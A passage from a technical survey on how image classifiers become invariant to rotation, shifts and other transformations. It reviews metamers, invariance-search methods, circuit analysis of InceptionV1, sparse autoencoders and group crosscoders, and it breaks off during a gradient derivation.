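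Adding neurons reduces the effect if each still responds to the same range of directions. For n evenly spaced neurons, with n a multiple of four, the similarity of two inputs 90 degrees apart varies by (2/n) tan(π/n). This is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.1 for eight. But training can bring the effect back. In one experiment, 15 neurons gradually lined up in only four directions.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in 1,000 small networks trained to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The more two networks differed in the angles their neurons preferred, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91). The preferred angles were almost unrelated to how well the networks reproduced the image (0.03).

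In ResNet-18, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, CKA also varied with the angle between rotated versions of an image. These models were not trained to treat all angles alike, so the experiment does not show that their features are equally useful at every angle, but it does show that the problem also occurs outside toy networks. A low CKA between upright and rotated images is therefore weak evidence that a layer has lost information. Lenc and Vedaldi tested this more directly by correcting the activations and checking whether the rest of the network could still classify the image.

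## Searching for invariances that nobody specified in advance

Testing a classifier with rotations, shifts and blurs only shows how it responds to those transformations. Classifier A from the four-pixel example, which outputs the largest pixel value, is invariant to wrap-around shifts. It also gives the same output for (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9), although no shift turns one into the other. A tester using a list of standard transformations would probably never try this pair, because the list doesn't include changing every pixel except the brightest.

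Most methods that search for invariances nobody specified in advance produce images that differ from each other but have the same effect on some part of the network. One method instead recovers the transformation itself, as a matrix.

### Solving for the transformation

The Lie derivative measures how fast a network's output changes under a given transformation. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) instead looks for the transformations that leave the output unchanged.

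They describe a continuous transformation by its generator, a matrix h that starts to move each point x in the direction hx. If the network's output F is invariant to the transformation, every data point x satisfies

Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ) hᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0,

where the sum runs over all i and j. The data point and the gradient are known, so this is a linear equation for the entries of h. For F = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y), three points are enough.

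1. At (1, 0), the equation gives h₁₁ = 0.
2. At (0, 1), it gives h₂₂ = 0.
3. At (1, 1), it then gives h₁₂ + h₂₁ = 0.

The only solutions are multiples of the matrix that moves (x, y) towards (−y, x), which is the generator of rotation.

A trained network rarely satisfies such equations exactly. Moskalev and colleagues therefore stack the equations into a matrix, with one row per data point, and compute its singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the output responds to one candidate generator, and a value near zero indicates an approximate invariance.

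The method needs a differentiable network and images that vary smoothly, so Moskalev and colleagues blur the images before training. It also needs a small number of unknowns, but a general h for a 784-pixel MNIST image would have 614,656 entries. For images they therefore allow only two-by-two matrices that act on the pixel coordinates, which leaves four unknowns. These matrices can represent rotation, scaling and shear, but not shifts or changes of colour, so the method still searches within a family of transformations chosen in advance. Like the Lie derivative, it can't detect reflections.

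They tested it on two small networks without convolutions, trained on randomly rotated digits. It recovered something close to rotation from both. The two-layer network's result also contained some scaling and shear, and the six-layer network's was cleaner. Rotation was expected because the training data contained it, so this experiment is a check of the method. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear transformations.

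### Images with matching activations

A search that generates images can find invariances without a family of transformations specified in advance. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed images from a layer's activations and compared several reconstructions to explore the layer's invariances. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed this approach into a test with human participants.

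The input is a photograph and an image of random noise. The photograph produces activations A in the chosen layer, and the noise produces A′. An optimiser then adjusts the pixels of the noise image in 24,000 small steps, with the network's weights fixed, to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

The result is called a model metamer, after the term in colour vision for physically different lights that look the same. The formula has no term for resemblance to the photograph, so any property of the noise that does not affect the layer can remain.

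A metamer's activations never match the photograph's exactly, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the match was far better than between randomly paired images and the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. Participants then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle or truck.

The experiments covered ten networks trained to recognise objects, five on ImageNet and five on larger collections. Metamers from the early layers generally looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People's accuracy fell for metamers from deeper layers, and for the last layers it was close to the 6 percent expected from guessing, compared with almost 90 percent for photographs. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, but the network gave them the same labels as the photographs. Networks trained without labels gave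 similar results.

Adversarial training, in which the network trains on images with small changes chosen to mislead it, made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Training on random changes of the same size did not help. Even after adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late layers less well than photographs.

The benefit doesn't seem to come from robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers (0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet. The version with less aliasing had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, mainly in the intermediate layers. Blurring before downsampling, which Zhang introduced to make networks less sensitive to shifts, may therefore also remove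 invariances that nobody specified in advance.

Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across models and layers, people and other networks largely failed to recognise the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the invariances are specific to one network and not required by the task. People might have individual invariances too, but this method cannot test for them because it requires access to all the activations.

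In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these peculiarities by matching one image to a photograph in several networks at once. Their optimiser cycles through the networks, taking ten steps on each. They matched layers at 20, 50 and 80 percent of each network's depth and tested the metamers on about 25 networks not used to make them.

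Metamers from four convolutional networks remained recognisable even at late layers, while those from four standard vision transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues report average recognition rates of 48, 55 and 42 percent for early, middle and late layers, whereas late-layer metamers had usually scored below 20 percent in previous experiments. Lukas and colleagues relied on other networks and measures of image quality, and did not run a trial with people.

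An image made this way shows an invariance that all the networks in the set share, but not whether any one of them also has strange invariances of its own. A tester who wants to find the faults of a particular classifier should therefore use that classifier alone.

### Pushing the images apart

The metamer objective does not reward difference, so repeated runs could return images that are nearly the same. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, had already proposed an objective that does. They studied one unit at a time, a unit being a single value in a feature map, and optimised a batch of images together to maximise

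L = Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here yᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, and P(xᵢ) is the probability of that image under a model of natural images. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured by their activations in the preceding layer. The minimum distance works better than the average because a batch made up of copies of two very different images has a high average distance but a minimum distance of zero. Cadena and colleagues set λ as high as they could while keeping the average activation above 90 percent of its maximum.

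The method was first tested on a model of a complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of one orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. In the model, every position of the bands gave at least 80 percent of the maximum response. Without the distance term, four out of six images converged on the same position, which would suggest that position matters. With the term, the six images spread evenly over all positions.

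For all 256 units in one layer of VGG-19, the distance term increased the smallest distance in the batch by a factor of 2 to 100. The effect was much smaller in a network with random weights, so training must have produced most of it. Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, regardless of the position or orientation of its lines. Others responded only to a shape in a specific place, such as a circle in the lower half of the patch, but its size and colour could vary. Cadena and colleagues chose two settings, α and the 90 percent threshold, by looking at the images. The method also describes only single units, and a later layer can undo or combine their invariances.

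Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, apply a similar idea to whole classifiers. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a reference image r and searches for an image x that does two things at once:

maximise ‖e(x) − e(r)‖ and minimise |u(x) − u(r)|.

Here e is an early representation, either the pixels or any hidden layer, and u is the activation of one later unit, usually the score for a class such as "cup". A pretrained generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm tries 50 lists at a time, ranks the pictures on both objectives, and uses the best 30 percent to propose new lists, for up to 500 rounds. The algorithm needs no gradients, so it also works on systems where we can only record responses.

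#### Comparison with rotation, shifting and scaling

Tausani and colleagues ran the search for 77 classes on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The reference for each class was an image optimised to produce a very high score for that class. The resulting images were further from the reference, pixel by pixel, than two typical ImageNet photographs are from each other. They were also further from the reference than any rotated, shifted or rescaled copy of it, and they preserved the score better than the strongest of those transformations did.

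The score still fell by 34 percent on average. Whether this counts as invariance depends on how large a drop one tolerates. The reference scores were extremely high, and most of the images found still scored within the top 0.1 percent of natural photographs, so the classifier still responded strongly to them as examples of the class.

Pushing an image's pixels away from the reference mainly changed its brightness and contrast. Pushing its representation in a middle layer away changed texture and colour, and doing the same in a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

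#### Comparison with metamers

Tausani and colleagues also made metamers and Stretch-and-Squeeze images from the same 120 photographs, using a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Six other adversarially trained networks then classified the images into 12 categories, so chance accuracy was about 8 percent. The table shows how often they chose the original photograph's category.

| ResNet-50 | Representation | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
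|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pixels | 99% | 22% |
| Standard | middle layer | 88% | 26% |
| Standard | late layer | 12% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained | pixels | 99% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained | middle layer | 99% | 86% |
| Adversarially trained | late layer | 99% | 89% |

The two methods show opposite trends for the standard network because they use the chosen representation in opposite ways. A metamer must match the original photograph's representation, so a metamer of the pixels is practically a copy of the photograph, while a late-layer metamer can differ in everything that the earlier layers discard. Stretch-and-Squeeze moves the representation away from the original and keeps only one class score fixed. When it changes the pixel representation, it can exploit insensitivity at any stage between the pixels and the output.

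In a test with 25 people, the Stretch-and-Squeeze images from the standard network were also easiest to recognise when they came from the late layer. Those from the adversarially trained network were harder to recognise when they came from deeper layers. Adversarial training thus brought the network closer to human perception mainly for pixel-level changes.

The low recognition rate for late metamers, 12 percent, may be partly due to failed optimisation. In the standard network's late layer, these metamers were at an average distance of 357 from their photographs, while two photographs of the same category were 385 apart, so the match was poor. In the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. Feather and colleagues had checked for this problem in their own experiments, where the activations matched closely and the remaining differences in match quality did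 not predict recognition.

The generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze was trained on natural images and is strongly biased towards images that resemble them, so it is unlikely to produce the noise-like images seen among late-layer metamers. Feather and colleagues deliberately used no such bias in their main experiments. When they added a bias towards smooth images, people recognised the metamers better, but the results then depended on the bias as well as the network.

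### Sampling what a layer has discarded

Rombach, Esser and Ommer, in *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020), model the discarded information directly, so that producing another example requires no new optimisation. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a code and reconstruct the image from it. The code E(x) contains nearly everything about the image x, including what the layer under study keeps, Φ(x), and what it discards, v. A second network t, which can also run backwards, learns to extract v from the code by minimising

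½‖t(E(x) | Φ(x))‖² − log |det ∇t(E(x) | Φ(x))|,

averaged over the training images. The first term pulls the values of v towards zero, and the second stops t from squeezing all of them into one point. Together they give v a standard bell-shaped distribution.

To see what a layer has discarded, one keeps a photograph's Φ(x) fixed, draws random values for v, runs t backwards, and decodes the results into images. The layer has discarded whatever varies across these images.

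Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a face recognition network, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. In deeper layers the faces turned in different directions, so the network had become less sensitive to pose, as a face recogniser should. But glasses remained visible in the samples from every layer. FaceNet had apparently learned to use them to identify people, which is a weakness because people don't always wear their glasses.

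This method can only produce images that are likely under the autoencoder's training data. Rombach and colleagues exclude unnatural images on purpose, so they would not find the noise-like metamers of the same network. The samples also pass through two learned networks to become pixels, and errors in either could change the activations. Running each image through the original network would show whether its activations still match.

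### Unwanted invariance

Classifier A gives the same output for (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), although a person would describe the first as a single bright dot and the second as plain white. This invariance makes the classifier useless for distinguishing dots from blank images.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed the same fault in trained networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Their classifier can be run backwards because it keeps the information that the class scores leave out. They combined the class scores of one image with the leftover information of another and ran the network in reverse, which produced an image that looked like the second but had the class scores of the first. These images show something recognisable that the classifier labels as something else, whereas a late metamer that looks like noise has no correct label.

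The usual robustness test detects only changes in the output, so it would miss this fault. Feather and colleagues explain that, for the same reason, a network that resists adversarial changes can still have metamers that people don't recognise.

Deeper layers leave more room for such faults. In a ResNet-101, Rombach and colleagues estimated that discarded information accounted for 7 percent of the variance in the autoencoder's code at a convolutional layer, 50 percent at a later layer and 85 percent at the class scores. Much of this loss is desirable, since a classifier does not need to retain the exact colour of the background.

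Only a comparison with human judgement, or with the requirements of the task, can show which part of the loss is harmful. Metamer experiments make this comparison by showing people images that a network treats alike. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) instead search for people's own invariances. They alter a photograph in directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, ask participants whether they can tell the result from the original, and use each answer to choose the next image. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to changes based on its late ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network and people differ more in early processing. Feather and colleagues found the largest discrepancy in late layers, but they asked people to name objects, while Kamao and colleagues asked them to detect differences.

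### From found images to a described property

If two images produce the same output, within some tolerance, the classifier is invariant to that one change of that one image. Many such pairs suggest a more general description, for example that the "cup" score does not depend on brightness. Such a description can be wrong in several ways.

When a search finds two images that give the same output, several changes between them may have cancelled out. Suppose a classifier outputs the sum of two pixels. A search could find (3, 1) and (1, 3), and someone who looks at the first pixel might conclude that it is free to vary, although changing that pixel alone would change the output. The images from Stretch-and-Squeeze differ from their reference in thousands of pixels, so many changes could compensate for each other.

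Images that lie between two found images may also behave differently. Classifier A outputs 1 for both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), but 0.5 for their average. Tausani and colleagues found evidence that real invariances also have a curved shape. They collected 500 images for the "chickadee" score from each of three representations. Describing each collection took between 230 and 340 straight directions, while a method that allows for curvature estimated only 10 to 30 independent ways to vary. Freely mixing the observed changes therefore may not give further invariant images.

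A network may have invariances that do not appear in the images a search finds. Feather and colleagues warn that their optimiser may not sample all metamers evenly, and searches that favour natural images cover only part of what a network accepts.

A description therefore needs its own test on images that the search did not produce. Cadena and colleagues ran such a test on their texture units. If a unit responds to a pattern at any position, there should be a large image of the pattern in which every patch activates the unit strongly. They optimised images twice the width of the unit's input patch, and found such patterns for many of the texture units but not for the shape units. Rombach and colleagues followed up the observation about glasses by replacing one attribute of a face at a time and measuring how far FaceNet's output moved. The average movement was 1.00 for glasses and 1.06 for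 gender, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for beard, smile, hair colour and age.

For the "cup" score, the corresponding test would change only the brightness of new photographs of cups, over a stated range, and compare the scores. This is the ordinary output test, which applies now that the invariance has been named.

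## How features and weights inside the network produce invariance

Output tests and layer scores can show that a classifier is invariant to a transformation and roughly where in the network the invariance arises. Explaining how it arises requires finding the features involved and the weights that connect them. A feature here is a pattern that one neuron or a combination of neurons responds to.

### Several detectors and a unit that combines them

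An example network takes an image of four pixels arranged around a centre, listed as (top, right, bottom, left). A quarter turn clockwise moves each value to the next position in the list, and the left value to the top. The first layer has four edge detectors. One subtracts the bottom pixel from the top pixel and replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU), so it responds to an edge with its bright side at the top. The others do the same for bright sides at the right, bottom and left. The second layer adds up the four results.

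| Image | Four detectors | Sum of detectors | Sum of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1,0,0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0,1,0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0,0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,0,0), a diagonal edge | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1,0,1,0), a stripe | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |

The detectors' outputs sum to 1 for an edge at any of the four orientations, so the second layer's output doesn't depend on which one it is. The first layer still encodes the orientation, because a different detector responds to each. The invariance holds only for quarter turns, since a diagonal edge activates two detectors and doubles the sum.

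The last column shows a cruder way to get the same invariance, adding up the pixels. The sum doesn't change under quarter turns, but it is also the same for a diagonal edge and a stripe.

We can tell which design a network uses from its weights, but not from a rotation test on its outputs alone. The four detectors here weight the pixels by (1,0,−1,0), (0,1,0,−1), (−1,0,1,0) and (0,−1,0,1), which are rotated copies of one pattern. A more direct test is to intervene by setting the second detector to zero. The network then stops responding to edges with the bright side at the right and works as before for the other three.

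### Families of features in InceptionV1

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) describes this kind of structure in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 trained on ImageNet. The network's architecture provides shifted copies of each feature, but not rotated, mirrored or resized ones. The researchers nevertheless found families of neurons that detect transformed copies of the same pattern.

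| Transformation | Example | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ten curve detectors at different orientations | mostly early layers |
| Change of size | circle detectors | small circles early, large ones later |
| Change of hue | one colour surrounded by its opposite | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Mirror image | dog snouts facing left and right | middle layers |

Rotating an image makes one curve detector respond less and the next respond more, so the family as a whole is roughly equivariant.

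The weights between families have a matching symmetry. If T replaces each neuron with its rotated copy, then the weight from neuron a to neuron b is approximately the weight from T(a) to T(b):

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b)).

For example, each curve detector has positive weights from earlier curve detectors at the same orientation and negative weights from those at the opposite orientation. Networks designed to be equivariant must satisfy this equation exactly, but InceptionV1 came close to satisfying it through training alone.

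Such weights can also make a neuron insensitive to a transformation. One neuron that responds to green surrounded by purple receives input from several detectors for a green-purple border, each at a different orientation, so it is insensitive to rotation. In another circuit, a horizontal line detector has positive weights from detectors for horizontal colour borders of every hue and negative weights from those for vertical borders, which makes it insensitive to hue but not to orientation.

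In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe how InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing either left or right. Over three layers, the network has one pathway for heads that face left and a mirrored pathway for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to both orientations, which the paper calls "unioning over cases". This surprised the researchers, because the network could have used a cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. However, some connections bypass the two pathways, so the union may not account for all of the later neurons' invariance.

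### Inspection by hand

Olah and colleagues found the families by looking through neurons, mainly using images optimised to excite each neuron and photographs that excited it strongly. They chose some examples because their weights were simple, and they warn that a family can have missing members or members with slightly different connections. In a talk the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well.

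The curve detectors received the most thorough study, in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020). When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one detector, its response faded as the response of the detector for the neighbouring orientation grew. They also tested artificial curves of many orientations, radii and colours, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The detectors were largely insensitive to colour and brightness and tolerated a wide range of radii. But the ten orientations they covered left two large gaps, which neurons that respond to two orientations partly filled. Barely visible changes to a curve could also alter a response by several standard deviations.

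Olah and colleagues also tested their account with a new network whose design forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be rotation-invariant. It classified images very badly, but it developed recognisable counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including curve detectors and detectors for the direction of fur. The architecture guaranteed that rotated copies would appear, so the experiment could test only which patterns would have them, and the evidence for the match with InceptionV1 is visual resemblance.

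### Removing and rebuilding parts of the network

In an experiment described in Olah's talk, removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks from InceptionV1's dog-head pathways caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The union account predicts this, just as removing one edge detector affects one orientation in the four-pixel example. It also predicts that left-facing animals would be unaffected. If accuracy fell equally for both directions, the detector would probably have a more general role.

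In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of the curve detectors by rebuilding them. They used a short program to set hand-chosen weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. They report that the artificial detectors approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The mechanism they describe is therefore sufficient to detect curves.

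Neither experiment shows that the whole classifier is invariant to rotation, and a family of rotated detectors does not imply it. Later layers must also respond in the same way to every detector in the family, and training does little to encourage this for most objects in ImageNet. In Lenc and Vedaldi's tests, for example, AlexNet retained most of the information needed to recognise a rotated object but could not use it.

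### Features that neurons share

Another weakness of studying neurons one at a time is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to a single neuron.

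A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find these directions. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per feature, scaled by the feature's strength. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activations while keeping the number of active features low. Researchers then examine which images activate each feature. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) reports that this method revealed many additional curve detectors in InceptionV1.

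*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the approach to all layers of three vision transformers and gives hand-written descriptions of about 6,600 features. In an early layer of a transformer trained with class labels, curve detectors together cover all angles. The paper also traces a circuit in which colour-contrast features feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. One early feature responds to an L-shaped corner when the corner is well aligned with the grid of patches, but not when a patch boundary splits it. A small shift of the image could switch this feature off.

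The paper tests its circuits by intervention for class predictions, but not for invariance. On 1,500 ImageNet images, removing a circuit's features in one layer reduced its features in later layers by 54.5 percent on average, compared with 35.6 percent for randomly chosen features. The curve circuit comes from gradient-based estimates of which features influence which.

Sparse autoencoders handle rotated objects inefficiently. In the four-pixel example, the first layer's activations for the four rotations of the edge are (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). These directions are at right angles to one another, and each feature has only one direction, so the autoencoder needs four features for a single edge. Nothing in its training links the four features as rotations of the same edge.

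### Group crosscoders

Gorton's group crosscoder learns what a feature looks like under every transformation in a group, so it can find families of features automatically. The experiment used the dihedral group of order 32, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and their 16 mirrored versions. The activations came from mixed3b, the InceptionV1 layer that contains the best-studied curve detectors.

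1. Make all 32 versions of a photograph and run each through InceptionV1.
2. Choose a position in mixed3b and record the activations there for the original, and at the corresponding position for every other version.
3. Compute the feature strengths from the activations for the original alone.
4. Use these strengths to predict the activations for all 32 versions.

The training loss for each example is

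‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖,

where x is the combined list of activations for all versions, x̂ is the prediction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder vector. The second term keeps most features inactive.

Each decoder vector consists of 32 blocks, one per transformation. With only the four quarter turns, the vector for an edge with its bright side at the top would be

(1,0,0,0 | 0,1,0,0 | 0,0,1,0 | 0,0,0,1).

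The vector for an edge with its bright side on the right has the same blocks but starts with the second and ends with the first. To test whether two features are copies of each other, Gorton therefore rearranges one feature's blocks in all 32 ways the group allows and takes the highest cosine similarity with the other feature.

Comparing the blocks within one vector shows how that feature responds to each transformation. If all 32 blocks are the same, the feature is invariant to the whole group. Gorton found that the blocks of a line feature matched after a 180-degree turn, while those of a curve feature matched only after a full turn. A handmade list of families would not directly give this information.

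On a two-dimensional map, the crosscoder's features formed clusters that largely matched the families already known from inspection. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer formed less distinct clusters. Part of this difference is probably due to the maps' different distance measures, since only the crosscoder's treats rotated copies of a feature as nearly identical.

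The crosscoder describes how the activations in one layer vary together as the image turns, which is evidence of equivariance in that layer. Gorton did not remove any of these features from InceptionV1 or change their strength, so the work does not show whether later layers use a family of features to produce an invariant output.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

A group crosscoder's decoder grows with the number of transformations. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by learning one direction per feature and a separate matrix M that describes how a transformation changes the activations. In the four-pixel example, M would move each value one place along. Applying it to (1,0,0,0) gives (0,1,0,0), and applying it again gives (0,0,1,0), so one feature and one matrix account for all four orientations.

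They train the two parts separately. The autoencoder has to give the same feature strengths, or the same rebuilt activations, for an image and its rotated copies. The matrix has to minimise

‖f(gᵖx) − Mᵖ f(x)‖²,

where f(x) stands for the layer's activations and gᵖ for p quarter turns. Lenc and Vedaldi also learned a linear map for each transformation, but here the powers of one matrix must account for every quarter turn. Groups that include reflections need a second matrix.

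The next table compares the R² of M's predictions of the activations after quarter turns with the R² of assuming that the activations don't change.

| Network and images | No change | Learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, drawn shapes | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ConvNeXt, galaxies | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Transformer based on DINOv2, blood cells | 0.78 | 0.88 |

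The small convolutional network's activations changed a lot, but in an almost perfectly regular way, while the transformer's activations for the same shapes hardly changed. For the blood cells, about a tenth of the variation fits neither description, so using one matrix for all images is only an approximation.

Erdogan and Lucic then trained simple classifiers on the features, for example to identify the type of a galaxy or blood cell. Classifiers were more accurate when trained on features from the equivariant autoencoders than on features from ordinary ones, even ones with four times as many features. Yet the equivariant autoencoders generally reconstructed the galaxy and blood-cell activations less accurately, so reconstruction accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the features are.

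The training objective makes these features invariant, so their invariance is not evidence about the original network. Only the comparison in the table describes the network itself. The extra classifiers show that the activations contain usable information about the object's type, but not that the network relies on these features.

### Mirrored filters in ReLU networks

The families in InceptionV1 have a separate neuron for each version of a pattern for a mathematical reason. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) shows that if every layer of a ReLU network is equivariant, transforming the image can only reorder the neurons in a hidden layer and rescale them by positive factors. For mirror images, each neuron must then either have a mirrored partner or respond equally to both versions.

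A network can also be invariant without this structure. If every picture of a face shows both ears, a detector for left ears responds to each picture and to its mirror image, so the network doesn't need a detector for right ears. Bökman and Kahl conjecture that convolutional networks usually develop the paired structure anyway if an image and its mirror image are equally likely in the training data. They tested this by changing all the weights of a network at once.

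1. Mirror every filter in a copy of the network.
2. Reorder the copy's channels so that they match the original's as closely as possible.
3. Average the weights of the two networks.
4. Measure how much accuracy the averaged network has lost.

If a layer's filters are (1,0) and (0,1), mirroring swaps them and reordering swaps them back, so averaging the mirrored filters with the originals changes nothing. If the filters are (1,0) and (1,1), their mirrored copies are (0,1) and (1,1). Averaging (1,0) with (0,1) gives (0.5,0.5), which can no longer distinguish left from right.

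The table shows the results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The invariance error is the change in the logits when the image is mirrored, relative to the size of the logits. The penalty is an extra training term that discourages such changes.

| Network | Accuracy | Invariance error | Relative loss from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, no mirrored training images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
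| VGG-11, mirrored training images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| VGG-11, mirrored images and penalty | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, mirrored training images | 76.1% | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, mirrored images and penalty | 75.4% | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained without labels (DINO) | 75.3% | 0.17 | 16.6% |

Averaging barely reduced accuracy in the networks trained with the penalty, which is strong evidence for mirrored pairs throughout the network. It reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in the ResNet-50 trained without the penalty, compared with about 20 points when averaging two separately trained networks.

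The DINO network is an exception, because it was more invariant than the ResNet-50 trained on labels without the penalty but lost far more accuracy from averaging. It may achieve its invariance differently, or the matching step may have paired the wrong channels, as it sometimes did even in networks with known pairs. The experiment covers only horizontal flips and convolutional networks. Because it changes every layer at once, it cannot show which pairs of filters produce a particular class's invariance.

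### Transformers trained on 3D shapes

A network can also become invariant without a detector for every orientation, by basing its output on quantities that the transformation leaves unchanged. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in small transformers that classify 3D shapes such as furniture. Each shape is a set of points, and each token starts as the coordinates of one point, with no positional encoding. The networks learned invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of scale from a limited number of transformed copies. Invariance to combinations of these was harder to learn, and invariance to stretching or shearing was harder still.

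**Rotation.** Attention weights depend on scores that compare pairs of points. If the score is the inner product, it stays the same when both points rotate by the same angle. For example, the inner product of (1,2) and (3,1) is 3 + 2 = 5. A quarter turn moves the points to (−2,1) and (−1,3), whose inner product is 2 + 3 = 5. In a network trained on rotated shapes, the attention weights hardly changed under rotation. This only partly explains the invariance, because attention uses these weights to mix vectors that may still rotate with the shape. If they do, later operations have to remove the orientation.

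**Translation.** In the first block of a network trained on shifted shapes, all points attended to a single landmark point, often the same one before and after a shift. The network adds the attention output to each token, and this output tended to point in the opposite direction from the token, as it would if the network were subtracting the landmark's position. For example, if the points are at 2 and 5 and the first is the landmark, their relative positions are 0 and 3. A shift of 10 moves the points to 12 and 15, but their relative positions are still 0 and 3.

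**Scale.** Transformers contain a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. It gives the same result for (1,2,3) and (2,4,6). However, a residual connection then adds back the unnormalised token. In the trained network, the attention outputs were much larger than that token, which reduced its effect on the sum.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained reduced networks from scratch. Networks without residual connections could not be both accurate and invariant to shifts, which would be expected if they have to subtract a landmark. A network with only normalisation and attention easily became invariant to scale. These experiments show which components are needed or sufficient for learning an invariance, but the evidence that the full networks use the proposed mechanisms is correlational, since it comes from patterns in their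 activations.

Vision transformers have the same attention, normalisation and residual connections, so similar mechanisms are possible there. But their tokens start as patches of pixels instead of coordinates, so shifting a photograph doesn't add a constant to every token, rotating it doesn't rotate each token's vector, and enlarging it doesn't multiply the pixel values by a constant. Subtracting a landmark would cancel a shift only if the positional encodings behaved like coordinates. Increasing the brightness can multiply the pixel values by a constant, so the scale mechanism may be more relevant to brightness than to size. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave both images and targeted interventions on trained networks to future work.

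## What saliency maps and other explanations of single predictions show about invariance

Tracing features and weights through a network takes a lot of work, so people who want to understand a classifier usually start with explanations of single predictions. One saliency map can't establish an invariance, as the four-pixel example showed. But a user can compute explanations for an image and its transformed copies and check whether the explanations agree.

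When a change to an image leaves the prediction the same, how the explanation should respond depends on its type. If a cat moves to the right, the pixels highlighted by a saliency map should move with it, so the map should be equivariant. Example-importance methods score training images by their influence on the prediction, and these scores should be invariant to the cat's position. A change in brightness moves nothing in the image, so the saliency map should stay the same.

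### Why gradients move with the image

Let P be a matrix that rearranges the pixels of an image, for example by a wrap-around shift or a quarter turn, and suppose that f(Px) = f(x) for every image x. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient map of x.

1. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives Pᵀ∇f(Px) = ∇f(x), by the chain rule. Here Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped.
2. If P only rearranges pixels, Pᵀ puts them back, so PPᵀ leaves every image unchanged.
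3. Multiplying both sides by P therefore gives ∇f(Px) = P∇f(x).
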